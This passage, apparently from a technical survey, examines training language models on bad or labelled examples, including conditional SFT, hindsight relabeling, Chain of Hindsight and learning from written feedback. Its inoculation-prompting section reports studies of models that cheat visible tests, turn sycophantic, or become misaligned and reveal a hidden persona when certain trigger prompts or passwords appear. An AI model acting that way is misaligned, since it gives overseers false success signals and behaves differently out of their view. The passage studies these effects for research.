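SFT on only the good-rated samples would produce the same second row, because those samples contain A and B in the ratio 0.20 to 0.15. With a perfect fit, the bad responses don't affect the model's behaviour under "good". That behaviour also maximizes the KL-penalized objective from reinforcement learning when the reward is $\log P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$ and the penalty weight is 1.

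Finer labels don't change this. If the label were the exact score, asking for 1.0 would produce A every time, but so would SFT on the responses that scored 1.0. Finer labels also leave fewer examples per label. If a developer asks for a score of 1.5, which never occurs in the data, Bayes' rule doesn't define an answer, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

The bad responses do matter if the developer uses both labels. The difference

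$$\log \pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{bad})$$

equals the log-odds that $y$ is good, minus a constant for the prompt. It ranks A above B, and B above C and D. Likra makes a similar comparison with two separately trained heads. But ordinary conditional SFT generates text from the "good" label alone.

### When shared parameters should help

Any advantage over filtering must therefore come from imperfect fitting, and in particular from the parameters that the two labels share. A wrong solution still contains grammar, formatting and facts about the subject, and much of what the model learns from these can carry over to responses generated under the "good" label. The benefit should be largest when good responses are scarce and bad ones resemble them in most respects, and small when good responses are plentiful.

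Sharing can also hurt, because a network whose output depends too little on the label will mix good and bad behaviour under both labels. Suppose its output under "good" is an even blend of the first two rows in the table. The wrong answer C then has a probability of 0.25, and the average reward is 0.59 instead of 0.83. Filtering would have avoided this by keeping C out of the data. The risk is greatest when labels are noisy or when the difference between good and bad responses is hard to learn.

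### Why asking for a high return can fail

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) finds that, in tasks with many steps, this kind of training produces optimal policies only under stronger assumptions than traditional algorithms need. Actions must have nearly predictable results, and the requested return must be common enough in the data.

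The first condition rules out luck. In Qin and Springenberg's two-lever problem, a policy conditioned on winning does no better than one trained only on the wins, because a lucky win has the same label as a certain one. Text generation involves no such luck, since appending a given token to a given text always has the same result. But raters disagree, and an agent's tools and users can be unpredictable. In the example, B keeps a probability of 0.43 because its good ratings count as much as A's.

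The second condition matters when no single attempt was good throughout. Suppose one attempt at a two-step task gets only the first step right, another gets only the second right, and both pass through the same situation in between. Each has a return of 1. A traditional algorithm estimates the value of each situation and can combine the two good steps for a return of 2. A return-conditioned policy was not trained on any attempt with a return of 2, so its training doesn't determine what it does when conditioned on that return. Labeling a whole response has the same weakness, because if a solution goes wrong in its last line, the model is trained to produce all of its correct steps under the label "bad".

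### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, used an instruction as the label. In their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), the model answers questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A program checks each answer and, if it is wrong, changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", so that the instruction matches the answer. The model trains on the relabelled examples with the SFT loss, and the updated model answers questions in the next round. Some examples begin partway through an output, so that the model learns to continue from there under the new instruction.

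Two further terms join the SFT loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha L_{\text{contrast}} + \gamma L_{\text{entropy}}, \qquad L_{\text{contrast}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, c_i)}{\sum_k P(y_i \mid x_k, c_k)}.$$

The contrastive term makes each output more probable under its own question and instruction than under the others in the batch. This discourages the model from ignoring the instruction, which is the main risk of sharing parameters. Unlike conditional SFT, HIR thus directly lowers the probability of outputs in the wrong context. The entropy term keeps the samples varied. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0.001.

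They tested HIR on 12 BIG-bench reasoning tasks, using FLAN-T5-large, an open model from Google. One baseline applied the same procedure but trained only on correct samples. The averages below come from their results for each task. The two middle columns cover puzzles in which five or seven people repeatedly swap objects.

| Method | All 12 tasks | 5 objects | 7 objects | Other 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
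| No training | 26.8% | 15.6% | 6.6% | 30.0% |
| PPO | 34.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| Correct samples only | 56.2% | 15.6% | 10.0% | 64.9% |
| SFT on reference answers | 64.1% | 17.0% | 13.4% | 73.9% |
| HIR | 67.7% | 61.2% | 42.6% | 70.8% |

More than half of HIR's lead over training on correct samples comes from the two swapping puzzles, where every other method scored below random guessing. On the other ten tasks, the lead shrinks to about six points, and SFT on the reference answers does better than HIR. Training on failures may really have helped on the puzzles, where successes are rare, but the scores are erratic. A smaller model trained with HIR scored 36.8% with five objects and 68.3% with seven, even though seven should be harder.

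The PPO baseline was probably too weak for a useful comparison. Zhang and colleagues tuned its settings on one task and let it update only two of the model's layers. They also found that HIR was sensitive to its own settings. On a puzzle about the order of three objects, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 48.3% without the entropy term, and to 23.3% without label smoothing, which stops the model from assigning too much probability to any one token. They did not report results without the contrastive term, so we can't tell how much the relabelling achieves by itself.

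Relabelling has since returned to reinforcement learning. *Replay Failures as Successes* applies it to instructions with several constraints. When a response meets only some of them, the method rewrites the instruction to fit the response and treats it as a success.

### Labels during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues added labels from the start of pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and used automatic tools to score every sentence or line of code. They put a "good" or "bad" token before each one, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. Labeling each segment worked much better than using one label per document. They ran separate experiments on toxic language, personal information and violations of Python's style guide.

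Toxicity, measured as a classifier's average score for the model's output, fell from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011 with labels. Filtering out low-scoring documents also worked well, and beat labels on code style. But Korbak and colleagues used distance from GPT-3 as a rough measure of lost ability, and filtering moved the models furthest from it on personal information and code. Filtering reused the remaining documents to reach the same number of training tokens, so the labelled models saw more distinct text. This fits the idea that bad examples help by teaching things unrelated to their faults. The labelled models roughly matched standard ones on language tests but did worse at writing working programs. On that task, the models trained on filtered data matched the standard ones when given 100 attempts.

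Adding the labels late was less effective. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 when they began halfway through, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also had another model search for prompts that provoked bad output. After ten rounds, the labelled model's scores were still up to ten times lower than the standard model's, but they had not stopped rising. Google later included similar labels in part of the pretraining data for PaLM 2.

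### Inoculation prompting

Conditional training deliberately teaches a model to produce bad responses on request. In the example, a prompt with the label "bad" raises the probability of the wrong answer C from 0.50 to 0.77. If the label is a special token, a developer can remove it from users' messages. But other text may have much the same effect on the model, and research on inoculation prompting has tested how often this happens.

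Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training data that requests the unwanted behaviour, then omits that instruction when the model is used. Two groups that had been testing the idea independently published it under the same name in October 2025. The method needs only a description of the fault, whereas conditional SFT needs a rating for each response. It also depends even more on generalization, because if every training example contains the instruction, the loss does not directly constrain what the model does without it.

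Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but often still in capitals. They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, for example where training on insecure code had led to harmful behaviour on other subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data nearly eliminated the wider misbehaviour, though the models still learned to write insecure code. An instruction of similar form that did not mention the fault did not have this effect.

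Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B only on programs that passed a visible test by cheating. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model still solved more problems correctly than before training. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and the false association between ambiance and good restaurant reviews. However, it could be sensitive to small changes in wording. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." removed much of the benefit for sycophancy.

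Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad response less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This fits the SFT gradient. If an instruction raises a response's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the step on its logit shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. Wichers and colleagues found supporting evidence: instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But none of their instructions made the Qwen 2 model cheat before training, and some still protected it. Either those instructions made cheating more likely without it appearing in samples, or the explanation is incomplete.

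### Does the behaviour stay behind the prompt?

Inoculation often does not confine the misbehaviour to the training prompt. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back the wider misbehaviour in inoculated models trained on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) got misaligned answers from inoculated models with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

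In their most extreme case, GPT-4.1 learned a Hitler persona from 90 answers that matched his biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. In nine of ten training runs, models inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when given that instruction. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought out the persona too, despite its opposite meaning. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it brought out the persona, so the wording matters a great deal.

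Dubiński and colleagues also tested conditions closer to reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own false answers or another model's. With the inoculation prompt restored, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers. Qwen3-32B did not improve in the same way.

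Training on responses with written reasoning reduced the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%, and training on only the final answers from those responses reduced it to 6.3%. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in its own reinforcement learning, and has started using it to train Claude. Those evaluations left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the models behave when that prompt or a similar one appears.

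A developer who wants to find the triggers can't rely on wording alone. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against five kinds of harmful advice. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. They also compared the model's internal activity just before it answered across many prompts. Prompts that produced activity more similar to that seen in training tended to be stronger triggers, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompts' text. For a model trained to write in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for internal activity and −0.24 for text. The method can help a developer rank candidate prompts, but it doesn't generate new ones.

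In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by adding examples of good behaviour without the instruction, which brings the method closer to conditional SFT. Only 5% of their distinct training examples had clean responses, but they repeated these to fill a quarter of the training data. The clean examples had varied prompts that did not request the fault, while all the others kept the inoculation prompt. In six experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation. Faulty responses mistakenly sorted into the clean examples caused much more leakage, but clean responses mistakenly placed under the inoculation prompt did little harm.

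The models still misbehaved when a prompt explicitly requested it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore replaced up to half of the faulty responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. Misbehaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion, as Bayes' rule would predict for a model that fits its data well. They also trained models to misbehave only when the inoculation prompt contained a password. These models misbehaved much less when the password was wrong or missing, or when the correct password came with an ordinary prompt. A developer could then remove the password from users' messages, much as it could remove a "bad" token.

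## How Chain of Hindsight trains on sequences of responses and feedback

In conditional SFT, the model trains on one labelled response at a time. Chain of Hindsight (CoH) puts two or more responses to the same prompt into one training sequence, with phrases that mark which is better, so the model learns to write later responses with the earlier ones in its context. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, expected these comparisons to teach a model to recognize and correct errors. The method needs no reward model and uses the same kind of loss as ordinary language modelling.

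### One training sequence

Liu and colleagues use the question of how to explain neural networks to a child. A person has compared two answers from a model and preferred the one that likens a network to a robot brain. A program then puts both answers into a template, for example:

| Part of the sequence | Text | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How to explain neural networks to a child? | No |
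| Feedback phrase | A bad answer is: | No |
| Worse response | Neural networks are used in … | Unclear |
| Feedback phrase | A good answer is: | No |
| Better response | A neural network is like a robot brain … | Yes |

In this order, the model can use the worse response when predicting the better one, but not the reverse.

Each training sequence uses a randomly chosen template. Liu and colleagues list 24 examples. Some suit any task ("bad: … better: …"), some mention summaries, and some describe the assistant as helpful or unhelpful. Half put the better response first. None includes a reason for the rating, because Liu and colleagues generated the phrases from ratings instead of collecting comments from people.

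Three of the 24 listed templates have their labels reversed, with the preferred response after "bad" and the other after "good". This may be a misprint. If training used them as printed, these templates would have trained the model on labels that contradict the ratings.

When the model is in use, the developer puts a positive phrase such as "Good" after the question, and the model writes a single response. This prompt contains no bad response, although in half of the training templates the good response follows a bad one.

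### Which responses the loss covers

The loss is the usual sum of negative log-probabilities, restricted to some of the tokens:

$$L_{\text{CoH}} = -\sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the sequence, and $m_i$ is 1 if that token counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. Tokens in the feedback phrases have $m_i = 0$, so the model sees them as context but isn't trained to predict them. If it were, it might finish a good answer and then write "a bad answer is".

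It is less clear whether the loss includes the first response. In one passage, Liu and colleagues train the model to predict every token outside the feedback phrases, which would include both responses. In another, they average the loss over the last response only, as they did in the first version, *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023).

The difference matters most for templates that put the better response first. If only the last response counts, these templates only train the model to write a worse answer after a better one. The other templates train it to write good answers, but always after a bad one, so the model never practices writing a good answer straight after the question, which is its task in use. If both responses count, the model gets that practice from the first response in a good-first sequence.

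The official code partly settles the question. The main example in Liu and colleagues' instructions for the code mixes four formats, "p,n,pn,np": a positive response alone, a negative response alone, and the two together in either order. Under either reading of the loss, the single positive responses train the model for the prompt it will get in use. Training on single responses is conditional SFT, so the recipe combines conditional SFT with comparisons. The instructions describe training on "p,n" alone as a variant that doesn't predict a sequence of outputs, which suggests that the full method predicts both responses.

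### What a perfect fit would give

Suppose that both responses in each pair are independent samples from the model, that raters always prefer the higher reward, and that they choose at random when the rewards are equal. Suppose also that both responses count in the loss. In a template that puts the good response first, the response after "good" is then the better of two samples. Its distribution is

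$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(2P_{<}(y) + P_{=}(y)\big),$$

where $P_{<}(y)$ is the chance that another sample has a lower reward than $y$, and $P_{=}(y)$ the chance that it has the same reward. In the four-response example, A gets 0.20 × (2 × 0.80 + 0.20) = 0.36. B gets 0.25 × (2 × 0.55 + 0.25) = 0.34, and C gets 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.28. The factor in brackets never exceeds 2, so even the best response can at most double its probability.

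For templates that put the bad response first, the distribution depends on that response. Responses with a higher reward than the bad one keep their original weight, responses with the same reward keep half of it, and responses with a lower reward get zero weight.

| Text before the response | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (original model) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
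| "Good" | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| "Bad" | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| "Bad", response C, "good" | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| "Bad", response B, "good" | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

One round of RAFT with $K = 2$ would produce the row for "good", and so would SFT on the preferred response from each pair. As with conditional SFT, the bad responses can therefore help only through shared parameters, if learning to improve on a bad answer also helps the model write a good one from scratch.

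The wrong answer C keeps a probability of 0.28 because labels from comparisons are relative. In 30% of pairs, one response gets the label "good" even though both have a reward of 0. Conditional SFT with a separate rating for each response avoided this and reached an average reward of 0.83. If raters chose the wrong response in a quarter of pairs, the average reward under "good" would fall from 0.56 to 0.46.

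Showing the model a bad answer can also make its next answer worse. After C, "good" only means "at least as good as C", and the average reward is 0.48, less than with no example at all. After B, "good" sets a higher standard, and the average is 0.85. In the ideal case, leaving out the bad response when the model is used does not lower the average reward compared with showing a typical wrong answer.

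A developer could also feed the model's own answer back as the worse response and ask for a better one. With a perfect fit, the average reward would rise from 0.56 for the first answer to 0.79 for the second and 0.90 for the third. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by asking for a summary and then twice for a better one, keeping the earlier attempts in the prompt. The CoH model's later summaries scored higher, but those from a model trained with PPO did not. This is an advantage of training on sequences, though the PPO model had not been trained to improve an earlier summary.

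The calculation also assumes that the model wrote the training responses. In the experiments, the responses came from existing datasets, and other models had written most of them. A model that fit these datasets perfectly would therefore reproduce their preferred responses, which is also what SFT aims for.

### Copying and forgetting

The two responses in a pair are often similar. If nine tenths of the better response repeats the worse one, a model can predict most of it by copying. It may then learn little about how to answer the question without a response to copy from, as it must after training.

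To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hide a random 0–5% of the earlier tokens during training. This is a light restraint, since even at the maximum rate a ten-token phrase stays fully visible about 60% of the time. At the 15% rate used in the first version, it would stay fully visible about 20% of the time.

Small models that have had no CoH training also tend to copy earlier attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models that call software tools, and measured how likely each was to repeat a failed call once the call and its error message were in the transcript. The log-probability of the failed call rose by 17.38 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 35 million. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they repeated the call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the text of the call itself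 and remained when the feedback was neutral. In another test, on repairing programs, error messages made models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program. CoH avoids this risk in ordinary use because the prompt contains no bad response, but a developer who asks for successive improvements puts earlier attempts back in the prompt.

A second addition to the loss protects the model's general ability by training it on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection, alongside the feedback data. Each update uses 512 feedback examples and 2,048 examples of ordinary text. A weight of 1.5 sets the relative strength of the two parts, but Liu and colleagues don't specify which part it multiplies. They used the same addition for all the baselines.

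On 22 standard language tasks, the CoH model lost no ability overall:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-J before fine-tuning | SFT | CoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.60% | 40.54% | 40.95% |
| One | 42.53% | 42.53% | 43.14% |
| Several | 39.38% | 39.59% | 39.98% |

Liu and colleagues call the gains moderate, but even that may overstate them. With no examples in the prompt, about four fifths of the improvement over the original model comes from one task, WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The original model's scores also come from an earlier paper, and small differences in testing could account for gaps of this size.

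### Human ratings against four other methods

The main experiments used GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, and models from Meta's OPT family. Liu and colleagues combined three sets of human comparisons: 19,578 pairs of answers from the WebGPT project, the HH-RLHF dialogues, and pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared CoH with SFT, conditional SFT, PPO, and SFT with an unlikelihood term, which directly lowers the probability of rejected responses.

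They report hiring 75 people to choose the better of two outputs or declare a tie. The raters judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. For the dialogues, the models wrote new replies within existing conversations, so the person's next message didn't always have to fit what the model had just written. The average results, in per cent, were:

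| CoH against | Summaries: CoH better / other better / tie | Dialogue: CoH better / other better / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 57.5 / 19.9 / 22.6 | 49.5 / 15.2 / 35.3 |
| SFT | 44.0 / 28.2 / 27.9 | 39.4 / 19.1 / 41.5 |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3 / 29.6 / 28.2 | 36.8 / 22.1 / 41.0 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7 / 21.4 / 17.0 | 56.0 / 13.9 / 30.0 |
| PPO | 45.3 / 30.8 / 24.0 | 36.9 / 23.4 / 39.8 |

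CoH won every comparison. The comparison with conditional SFT is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in whether good and bad responses share a sequence. Excluding ties, raters preferred CoH to conditional SFT 59% of the time on summaries and 62% on dialogue. CoH's lead over plain SFT was only slightly larger, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from putting good and bad responses in the same sequence.

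The tables don't include margins of error or the number of comparisons. If raters compared CoH with conditional SFT on 100 summaries, the 12.7-point lead could easily be due to chance, but with 500 it almost certainly wouldn't be. The number of raters is also uncertain, because the first version of the paper reports 15 raters, while the published version attributes some of the same figures to 75.

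CoH's lead over PPO varied by criterion. Its summaries led by 20.3 points on coverage but only 6.9 on accuracy, and its dialogues led by 19.4 points on harmlessness and 7.6 on helpfulness. Length may explain some of the lead on coverage, because a longer summary can include more of the post. In one of the paper's examples, CoH's summary is more than three times as long as the original GPT-J's. Liu and colleagues don't show PPO's or SFT's summaries of the same post, so readers can't tell from the examples whether length contributed to the lead.

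Automatic tests gave a similar ranking. On ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, CoH scored highest, followed by PPO, with conditional SFT close behind PPO. CoH also came first, and PPO second, in a test of how often each model could identify the preferred dialogue in a pair. Adding the unlikelihood term made SFT worse on this test, which may mean that the baseline was poorly tuned or that the term damaged the model. In either case, CoH's large lead over SFT with unlikelihood is little evidence of how it compares with better ways of lowering the probability of bad responses.

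### Language feedback and model size

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of CoH with only binary feedback, such as "good" and "bad", to test whether the more descriptive templates helped. Human raters preferred the full version's summaries 15.1% of the time and the binary version's 10.6%, with 74.3% ties. (The accompanying text gives 14.1% and 11.6%.) The binary version also beat PPO, by 42.4% to 32.1%, so most of CoH's lead over PPO doesn't depend on the more descriptive wording.

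The small difference is unsurprising because the descriptive templates contain no more information about a response than the binary ones. "A bad summary is" identifies the task but not which fact the summary got wrong. This experiment therefore can't show how much a model would learn from specific criticism.

Model size mattered more. On summarization, the smaller CoH models did slightly worse than the SFT baselines, while the larger ones did better than both SFT and PPO. A small model may be less able to use a comparison in its context, in which case the first response would mostly be a distraction. CoH's advantage grew with size across the models tested, but these were small by current standards, and the trend may not continue. A much stronger pretrained model might benefit more from the comparisons, or it might benefit less because it already has most of the abilities they train.

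Liu and colleagues also compared CoH with Koala, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations between users and ChatGPT. CoH, trained on the same public preference data as before, did about as well as Koala in human ratings, while SFT and conditional SFT did considerably worse. A model trained on both kinds of data did slightly better than Koala. The public data came from much weaker models than ChatGPT, so comparisons between mediocre responses seem to have partly made up for a lack of good demonstrations.

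### The cost of longer sequences

Liu and colleagues list longer sequences as a limitation, especially when a chain contains several rounds of feedback. With a prompt of 100 tokens and two responses of 300 tokens each, SFT on the preferred response processes 400 tokens, and conditional SFT on both processes 800. A single CoH sequence processes 700 plus the feedback phrases, slightly fewer than conditional SFT because the prompt appears only once. But the four formats in the code's main example add up to about 2,200 tokens per pair of responses.

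That also complicates the comparison with conditional SFT. Each response appears three times in the four formats, once alone and once in each order. Unless the baselines trained on the data for correspondingly longer, CoH trained on each response more times, which could account for some of its lead. Liu and colleagues report tuning the baselines carefully, but they also designed CoH, and small differences in effort or settings could produce gaps as large as those in the table.

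### CoH in other researchers' comparisons

Independent tests of CoH are rare. In 2023, two groups used it as a baseline for their own methods, and in both cases it got lower reward-model scores than SFT.

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, then on versions of the dataset with a third response from Alpaca or ChatGPT added to each pair. A reward model that had played no part in training scored the results, with higher scores better:

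| Training data | SFT on the best response | CoH | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.83 | 45.00 | 52.75 |
| With a response from Alpaca | 57.66 | 47.15 | 59.27 |
| With a response from ChatGPT | 63.83 | 55.58 | 64.10 |

CoH improved on LLaMA-7B's score of 38.94 before fine-tuning, but the third response helped SFT far more than it helped CoH. CoH still had to model the two weaker responses in each set, and may sometimes have confused the labels and imitated those responses.

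CoH's shortfall on the original pairs came mainly from the harmlessness part of the dataset, where it scored 45.47, compared with 55.96 for SFT and 51.16 for the model before fine-tuning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, CoH's largest lead over SFT on dialogue was in harmlessness. The base models, training settings and judges all differed, so the cause of the discrepancy is hard to identify. CoH had the highest BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference response. It apparently learned to write replies that resembled the dataset's in wording but that the reward model scored lower.

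The second comparison is in *Beyond Imitation* (2023), which fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on about 17,000 pairs, each containing a poor response from Alpaca and ChatGPT's improved version of it. SFT scored 4.56 on the reward model and CoH 4.24, level with DPO at 4.23 and above the original model's 3.96. The table also gives an average over seven measures, including tests of knowledge, truthfulness and bias. Applying the paper's own formula to CoH's individual scores gives an average of 31.3, practically equal to SFT's 31.1. The table prints 32.7 for CoH, but it seems to have swapped the averages for CoH and RRHF, which is in the next row.

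The CoH baseline in *Beyond Imitation* was also a reduced version. It put "A helpful answer" or "An unhelpful answer" before the responses, but omitted the random masking of earlier tokens and the pretraining text. The paper justifies these choices by the smaller dataset and the need for a fair comparison with PPO. SFT had an advantage too, because the experimenters chose its best checkpoint by reward on the test set. The result is therefore weak evidence against the full method, but it shows that a simpler implementation doesn't necessarily keep CoH's benefits.

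*CLHA* (2024) also lists CoH among its baselines. Its SFT row is identical to the one in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* in all ten columns, so *CLHA* probably reused the earlier results instead of rerunning the baselines. An independent programmer, mukhal, reimplemented the method in *CoH-pytorch* but has published no results with the code. No published study appears to have repeated the original human evaluation.

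These tests had their own biases, since each group was promoting a new method, and reward model scores are less reliable than human judgments. Still, only the experiments by CoH's inventors showed a large advantage over SFT. In the two independent comparisons, CoH earned lower rewards than SFT, though at least one of them tested a simplified version of CoH.

### Later uses of the idea

Liu and Abbeel, two of the method's inventors, soon took it back to reinforcement learning in *Emergent Agentic Transformer from Chain of Hindsight Experience* (2023). They trained a model on sequences of several attempts at a task, sorted from the lowest total reward to the highest. They wanted the model to combine information from imperfect attempts, which earlier transformer policies could not do directly. Sorting also makes the order consistent, because every attempt is at least as good as the ones before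 it, whereas half of the language templates in CoH go from better to worse.

More recent methods keep parts of the design but drop the fixed pairs. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce responses that fit a given piece of written feedback. The model then generates new responses conditioned on positive feedback, receives new comments on them and trains again. This method uses free-text feedback and trains on the model's own new responses, both of which Liu and colleagues had left for future work, but it conditions on feedback for one response instead of a chain.

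*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) also uses a sequence of responses and feedback, but builds it while the model is in use. The model attempts a problem, receives feedback and tries again with its earlier attempts in its context. The feedback can be the result of running a program, a comment from a model or a judgment of whether the answer was correct, and one version gives no feedback. The earlier attempts can therefore help the model with the current problem, whereas in CoH they can help only through what the model learned from them during training.

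## Learning from written feedback on a failed response

A written comment can identify the fault in a bad response, whereas the phrases in Chain of Hindsight's training sequences came from ratings and could only mark it as bad. When a program crashes, a coding site may return the type of error, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it, while a checker would only give the program a score of 0. In the four-response example, C and D both have a reward of 0, but a reader might comment that C uses the right method but drops a minus sign in its third step, and that D doesn't address the question. The comment on C locates the error and implies a correction without faulting the other steps. Comments can also distinguish responses of similar quality. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* gives the example of a response that is "redundant but correct"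 and another that is compact but full of typos, which might both score 0.8.

Feedback is slow for people to write. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, found that annotators took about 61 seconds to choose the better of two summaries, 182 seconds to write feedback on one, and 195 seconds to write an ideal summary themselves. Writing feedback took about three times as long as a comparison and nearly as long as a demonstration. Most later experiments therefore use feedback from programs or other language models.

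Suppose the model has written C, receives the comment about the minus sign and generates a new response. The second row below is invented, but it shows the kind of improvement these methods rely on.

| | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| After reading the comment | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Users want a good answer the first time, so training has to teach the model to match the second row's quality without the comment.

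### Imitating revised responses

Scheurer and colleagues' method, Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), fine-tunes the model on its corrected responses:

1. The model writes a response to each prompt.
2. A person writes feedback on the response.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the response and the feedback, and writes several revisions.
4. A language model estimates how likely each revision is to have incorporated the feedback, and the highest-scoring revision is the one to keep.
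5. SFT trains the original model to produce the kept revision from the prompt alone.

In the example, if the selection were perfect, the best of five revisions would be A 99% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of five first attempts. The difference is larger when good responses are rare. If the model wrote A only 1% of the time, five first attempts would include it about 5% of the time, but a good comment might still lead the model to write it.

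Scheurer and colleagues tested one round of ILF on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. FeedME, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote the first summaries and five revisions of each. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on different sets of summaries. Human judges compared the results with summaries written by people:

| Source of summaries | Preferred to the human summary |
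|---|---|
| FeedME | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, best of 64 samples | 50.8% |

ILF's lead over SFT on human summaries is only about one standard error. The much larger jump in the last row came from a reward model that Scheurer and colleagues trained on comparisons. Picking the best of 64 FeedME summaries with that reward model also beat ILF alone. Comparisons therefore helped more than comments and took a third of the annotation time, although the developer has to generate 64 summaries for every request.

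The comments also account for only part of the improvement in the revisions. Revisions that FeedME wrote without feedback beat the first summaries 59.4% of the time. Feedback raised this to 63.9%, and selecting the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Length may explain some of the improvement, since 77% of the comments concerned missing content. When Scheurer and colleagues compared ways of selecting a revision, the longest revision beat a random choice 65% of the time, while the language model's choice did so 56% of the time.

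A model also has to be capable enough to act on a comment. In a test where the feedback named up to three offensive words to delete from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time, and smaller ones less than 2%. Wrong feedback is harder to detect, because ILF's selection step favors revisions that follow the comment, whether or not the comment is right. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones too.

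### ILF as Bayesian inference

Scheurer and colleagues also derive ILF from Bayes' rule. The current model $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the prior, and the evidence is the statement $I = 1$, meaning that the response is good. The posterior is the distribution that conditional SFT aims for with the label "good". Sampling from it is hard when good responses are rare, so ILF samples from another distribution $q$, which consists of writing a response, getting feedback, revising and selecting. For any $q$,

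$$\log P(I=1 \mid x) \ge \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, P(I=1 \mid x,y)}{q(y)},$$

with equality when $q$ is the posterior. ILF tries to raise the right-hand side in two alternating steps. Feedback and selection should bring $q$ closer to the posterior. SFT on samples from $q$ then raises $\sum_y q(y) \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the only part that depends on the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same interpretation.

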